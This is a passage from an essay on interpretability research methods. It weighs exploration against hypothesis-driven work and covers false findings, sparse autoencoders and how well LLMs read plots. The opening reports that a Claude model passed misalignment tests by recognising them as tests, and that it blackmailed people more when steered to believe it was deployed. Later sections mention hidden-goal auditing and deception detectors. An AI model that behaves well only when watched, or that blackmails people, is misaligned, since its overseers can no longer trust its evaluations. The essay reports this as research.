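Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. His team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps explain why. The model had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it recognised that they were tests. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered it towards believing it was in real use. It blackmailed people more often, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

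Searching for the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because the researchers might have created the misbehaviour they were trying to measure. They could safely aim to stop the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but many vectors did that without producing any blackmail. They had to keep experimenting to understand what was happening.

Nanda and his co-authors consider Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploration, but give two reasons why most researchers should still accept tighter limits. First, the team is among the first to study the internals of new frontier models and has private training data, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. Second, it has great research taste. Access can't explain the success of the Assistant project, though, because Lu and colleagues used models from Google, Alibaba and Meta that anyone can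 download. The remaining explanations are taste and luck, and one success is not enough to tell which is right.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a broader objection in the comments on the December post. He argued that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world even after developing them, let alone before. Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about.

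Ngo's examples count more against some of the limits than others. Newton could easily have met the requirement for a validated prediction, since his theory predicted the motions of the planets. He would have had more trouble justifying his subject as useful, and neither he nor Darwin would have made much progress in two weeks.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) made a similar case using Galileo, who had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks AI gives scientists their first chance to study what thinking is in something other than a human mind, and that they should do so even if nothing practical comes of it. A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing a major scientific question, not idly looking around. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the text. This brings him closer to Nanda's advice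 to choose the setting carefully, although Bau would choose it for its scientific importance.

Whether time-boxes help depends partly on how often good ideas are slow to show promise. Suppose a researcher has eight weeks, and each direction has a 5% chance of producing a finding in the first two weeks and a further 10% chance by the end of the eighth. Trying four directions for two weeks each yields 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 findings on average, while spending all eight weeks on one yields 0.15. But if the slow findings are worth twice as much, the single long attempt is worth 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.25, which is more than the four short ones.

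Nanda and his co-authors accept that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work, and they want part of the field to keep doing it, though their own team disagrees about how much to do. They favour time-boxes because they think researchers already find curiosity-driven work the most appealing and tend to persist too long with unproductive ideas. They conclude that the next researcher should probably move towards pragmatism. This is a judgement about the current balance of the field, and they admit they find it hard to tell how many people are working on what.

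Other critics are more concerned about the proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on a metric, the work that scores well survives, whether or not it produced understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the December post, warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Nanda and his co-authors raise the same danger, noting that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

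They also argue that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In their example, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tried to discover it. But the second group had access to the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. The authors acknowledge that some of the successful solutions amounted to a fancy search through the text.

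## Does exploration produce false findings?

Researchers who disagree about how long to explore can still agree that exploring turns up interesting results, but few critics have asked Nanda whether those results are true. The handful of comments under *How I Think About My Research Process*, the post in which he set out the four stages, contain no objections. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers six common complaints about the field, such as that it has done little for AI safety. None concerns free exploration, which Potts praises.

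Scientists and statisticians have argued for decades about whether it is safe to explore data without a hypothesis. Their arguments apply to Nanda's method, though they weren't responding to him.

### Looking many times

Someone who looks at enough plots will eventually find a pattern by luck. Suppose there is nothing to find, and each plot has a 5% chance of showing something that seems real. If the plots are independent, a researcher who looks at 40 of them has a 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one false pattern, and will find two on average. At Nanda's pace of a new plot every few minutes, looking at 40 might take an afternoon.

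In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr described how such patterns get into journals. He coined the name from "hypothesizing after the results are known". Researchers find a pattern, think of an explanation, and write the paper as if they had predicted it. Readers then believe the hypothesis passed a test, though the researchers got it from the same results.

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that honest researchers who run only one analysis can have a similar problem. After seeing the data, a researcher might reasonably drop some outliers or compare only the men. Different data would have led to different choices, any of which could have produced a striking result. The number of analyses the researcher ran therefore understates how many chances there were to find something.

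In exploration as Nanda describes it, each result shapes the next experiment, so the work consists almost entirely of forking paths. It becomes HARKing only if the researcher hides this. *The Assistant Axis* comes close to HARKing as Kerr described it, because it leaves out the undirected work that led to its hypothesis. The omission probably did little harm, since Lu and colleagues got new evidence from the steering experiments.

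### Patterns that hold up but mislead

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found activity that seemed related to emotion, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. One demonstration compared such a network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold.

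A standard correction for multiple comparisons gets rid of findings that are due to luck, but it doesn't help when a misleading effect is too large to be luck. A probe can do much better than chance even on a random network, because random calculations preserve some information about the text. Researchers can check for this by running the same method on randomised copies of the network and seeing whether the trained one does better. If the trained network were no different from 20 random copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all, or just under 5%. Li and colleagues made a simpler comparison of this kind by training probes on an untrained version of Othello-GPT.

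A recent case involving sparse autoencoders shows that random networks can't expose every mistake. Several groups had looked for units that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and interpreted them as representing the reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they chose the 100 units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text.

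They then took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the words or phrases that activated each unit most strongly. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the units. Many of them had apparently been responding to words common in written reasoning, such as "Wait". For the remaining units, Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples. It produced text without reasoning that activated the units, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No unit met their criteria for tracking reasoning.

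They also suggest that this happens because training a sparse autoencoder penalises activity in its units, which favours simple signals. Suppose "Wait" contributes a signal of strength 1 in a single direction, while everything else about the reasoning has the same total strength but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every value and sets anything below 0.3 to zero, the signal for "Wait" shrinks to 0.7 and nearly all the rest disappears. This is a simplified model of one step of training.

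The original pattern was real. The same units would probably have been more active on a new collection of reasoning text, so repeating the comparison would have confirmed the pattern without correcting the interpretation. However, the criteria were strict. A model's reasoning could be spread over many units, and then no single unit would meet them.

### What the safeguards can catch

Nanda's main protection against false findings is the understanding stage. Before testing a hypothesis, he would set a timer for five minutes and list the ways it could be false. He also recommends informal pre-registration, in which researchers track which results they got before making a claim and which after. In the write-up, they should include randomly chosen examples as well as striking ones. A hand-picked example is enough only when the claim is that at least one such example exists.

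Nanda is most suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are dull while a fair number of false ones are exciting. If half of 100 findings are true, and 5 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones are exciting, then an exciting finding has a 75% chance of being false, compared with 50% for findings in general. These numbers are invented, but Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough.

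The safeguards work only if the researcher tests the hypothesis on evidence that did not suggest it. In the example of the 40 looks, any false pattern will still appear if the researcher rechecks the same data, but it has only a 5% chance of reappearing in fresh data. Testing on fresh data therefore lowers the chance that at least one false pattern survives from 87% to about 10% (1 − 0.9975^40). Interpretability researchers can often do this easily, because they can get fresh data by writing more prompts.

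Misleading patterns need a different kind of evidence. The researcher has to think of a more mundane explanation and find an experiment where it would lead to a different result, as Ma and colleagues did by inserting words. Nanda gives the example of a method for making models unlearn information, which seemed to depend on a meaningful direction in the activations until other researchers found that a random direction worked just as well. His Othello project passes this test fairly well, since he used probes to get new evidence for an idea that came from one neuron. However, he also adjusted his edits by hand, which was another forking path.

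All of this depends on researchers being willing to attack their own ideas. Nanda thinks telling people to be more sceptical is fairly ineffective, because insufficient scepticism "just feels like doing research". He therefore prefers routines, such as imagining an obnoxious critic who refuses to believe the result. He also recommends rewriting key experiments by hand if an AI model wrote most of the code, in case the model introduced a bug.

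### Starting from competing hypotheses

The physicist John Platt would have objected to the order of Nanda's stages. In *Strong Inference* (1964), he argued that fields such as molecular biology were progressing unusually fast because their researchers systematically listed several possible explanations, designed and ran an experiment that would rule some of them out whatever the result, and repeated the process with the rest. Considering several explanations also made them less attached to any one. By this standard, a researcher who spends a week plotting with no hypothesis rules nothing out.

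Nanda's ideal experiment for the understanding stage is much like Platt's, in that it distinguishes conclusively between several plausible hypotheses. But he disagrees with Platt about when a researcher is ready to run it. Platt's method starts with a list of possible explanations and leaves it to the researcher to think of them, but Nanda expects early lists to omit the true explanation.

The biologists Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, went further, claiming that a hypothesis can stop researchers from noticing what is in their data. To test this, they gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. They asked one group to test three hypotheses:

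- Men and women differ in their average number of steps.
- Women who take more steps have a lower body mass index.
- Men who take more steps have a higher one.

They also asked the students who had been given hypotheses whether they could conclude anything else. The other group got no hypotheses and only had to say what they concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

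Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla (64%), compared with five of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher reported that the first group was almost five times more likely to find it, but this figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is about two and a half.

With 33 students, the result is far from certain. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculated that the data were about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if they make no difference. Someone who was undecided before seeing the data should be about 86% confident afterward that the effect exists, though it could still be tiny. The two groups also received different instructions, which *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) quotes. The students without hypotheses were told to "Examine the data appropriately!",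 while the others were told to choose a statistical test and calculate a P-value. This difference alone might have led the students without hypotheses to plot more.

Yanai and Lercher also explored their own results. They noticed that students with hypotheses seemed more likely to give up early, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so they offered it as an idea for future experiments. Nanda would want researchers to treat findings from exploration this way.

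### The argument over the gorilla

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that nobody explores without a hypothesis, because even deciding what to measure involves a guess about what matters. Even on a fishing expedition, they argued, the choice of net depends on what one hopes to catch. They also doubted that finding a gorilla resembled making a discovery. Everyone can recognise a gorilla, they argued, and this one had nothing to do with health, so missing it was like a meteorologist failing to notice a gorilla-shaped cloud.

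In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that the gorilla was only a way to record whether students had plotted the data, a basic step that can also reveal clusters and outliers. They accepted that explorers need background knowledge, but said their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover every expectation. Most scientists use the word for an idea they set out to test.

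Both sides then claimed the same discovery as support. Denis Noble, one of Felin's co-authors, had worked on an electrical current in the heart that researchers called "funny" because it behaved strangely. Yanai and Lercher saw this as a case of puzzling data leading to a new theory. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues replied in *Data bias* (2021) that the current was strange only in light of an existing model of heart rhythm.

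Nanda can accept both accounts, since he wants explorers to make guesses so that they can notice when something is surprising. The experiment is also only weak evidence against Platt, because its three hypotheses were not rival explanations of anything and the students could test them without plotting the data. If the result is real, it suggests that people who are busy with a checklist may forget to look at their data. That supports Nanda's advice to plot early, but one plot would have been enough to find the gorilla, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether researchers should explore for weeks.

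### AI models as explorers

*Your AI can't see gorillas* describes AI models that plotted the data and still missed the gorilla. In February 2025, its author gave the dataset to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open-ended instructions, but didn't try the version with hypotheses, so this was only half of the original experiment. Both models made a scatter plot, and neither noticed anything odd about it. When the author uploaded the plot as an image, ChatGPT replied that the points had accidentally formed an artistic pattern and Claude concluded that the data looked artificial, but neither recognised the gorilla.

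In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) tested how expectations affect models by secretly altering well-known datasets. In a table of cars, for instance, they reversed the horsepower figures so that fuel efficiency appeared to rise with horsepower. Three leading models plotted the altered data but described the usual trend, in which efficiency falls. The models could read plots well. When Posit, the software company that published this work, showed models only the finished image, without having them write the code, they scored between 87% and 100%. Like the students' hypotheses, the models' expectations seem to have interfered with what they noticed in the data.

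Newer models are much better at this. Couch and Altman (2026) reported in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for one released in June 2026. They expect that a human data scientist would score close to 100%.

Posit (2026) then built a harder test from realistic flaws, such as a stuck sensor or missing values filled in along a straight line. In July 2026, the best models scored 16%. They usually caught the flaws when Posit made them a little more obvious, so they seem to struggle to see subtle patterns. Models also did worse when they added a fitted line to the plot without being asked. Posit has a commercial interest in these results because it makes a data assistant that leaves more of the decisions to the user, but the results are still a good reason for researchers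 to look at the plots themselves.

AI models also make it easy to look many more times. If an agent made 400 plots where a person would have made 40, the expected number of false patterns would rise from two to 20, and the person would have to test them all or have the agent do it.

### Taste and cheap experiments

Beginners are poor judges of which patterns deserve a test. Nanda concedes most of this objection, and adds that taste acquired in another field often transfers poorly. One reader of his series reported improving at the later stages of research first, and became passable at testing hypotheses before becoming passable at exploring. If this one person's experience is typical, beginners have to start each project with a stage they are worse at than the later ones.

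To limit the time lost to early mistakes, Nanda recommends spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He says beginners can extend a published paper instead of trying to find the best possible idea. After each project, he advises them to spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what they would do differently. They can then move on to sprints of one or two weeks, dropping each project at the end unless it is going very well.

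Some of the starter projects Nanda suggests have a known answer. In one, the beginner tries to discover a secret word that researchers have trained a model to hide. Projects like this are especially useful for learning to avoid false findings, because the beginner can check within days whether a convincing pattern was real. Nanda thinks it is good for beginners to feel certain about an idea once or twice and then find out they were wrong.

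People can learn this way only if experiments take little time and money, and in many fields they don't. Felin and colleagues point to gravitational waves, which physicists had predicted long before they built detectors sensitive enough to find them in 2015. Nobody could have discovered the waves by trying things out for a few days, because physicists needed the theory to know what to build.

Yanai and Lercher describe a project that measured gene activity in the embryos of five species of worm to learn how the genes regulate one another. The researchers instead found a distinctive stage of development. Plotting such a dataset in a new way takes little time, but collecting a second one to test what the plots suggest may be expensive and take years. Researchers in fields where data is this hard to collect can explore as freely as Nanda does if they set aside part of the data for testing before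 they start. Otherwise, their findings will remain hypotheses until someone runs another experiment.
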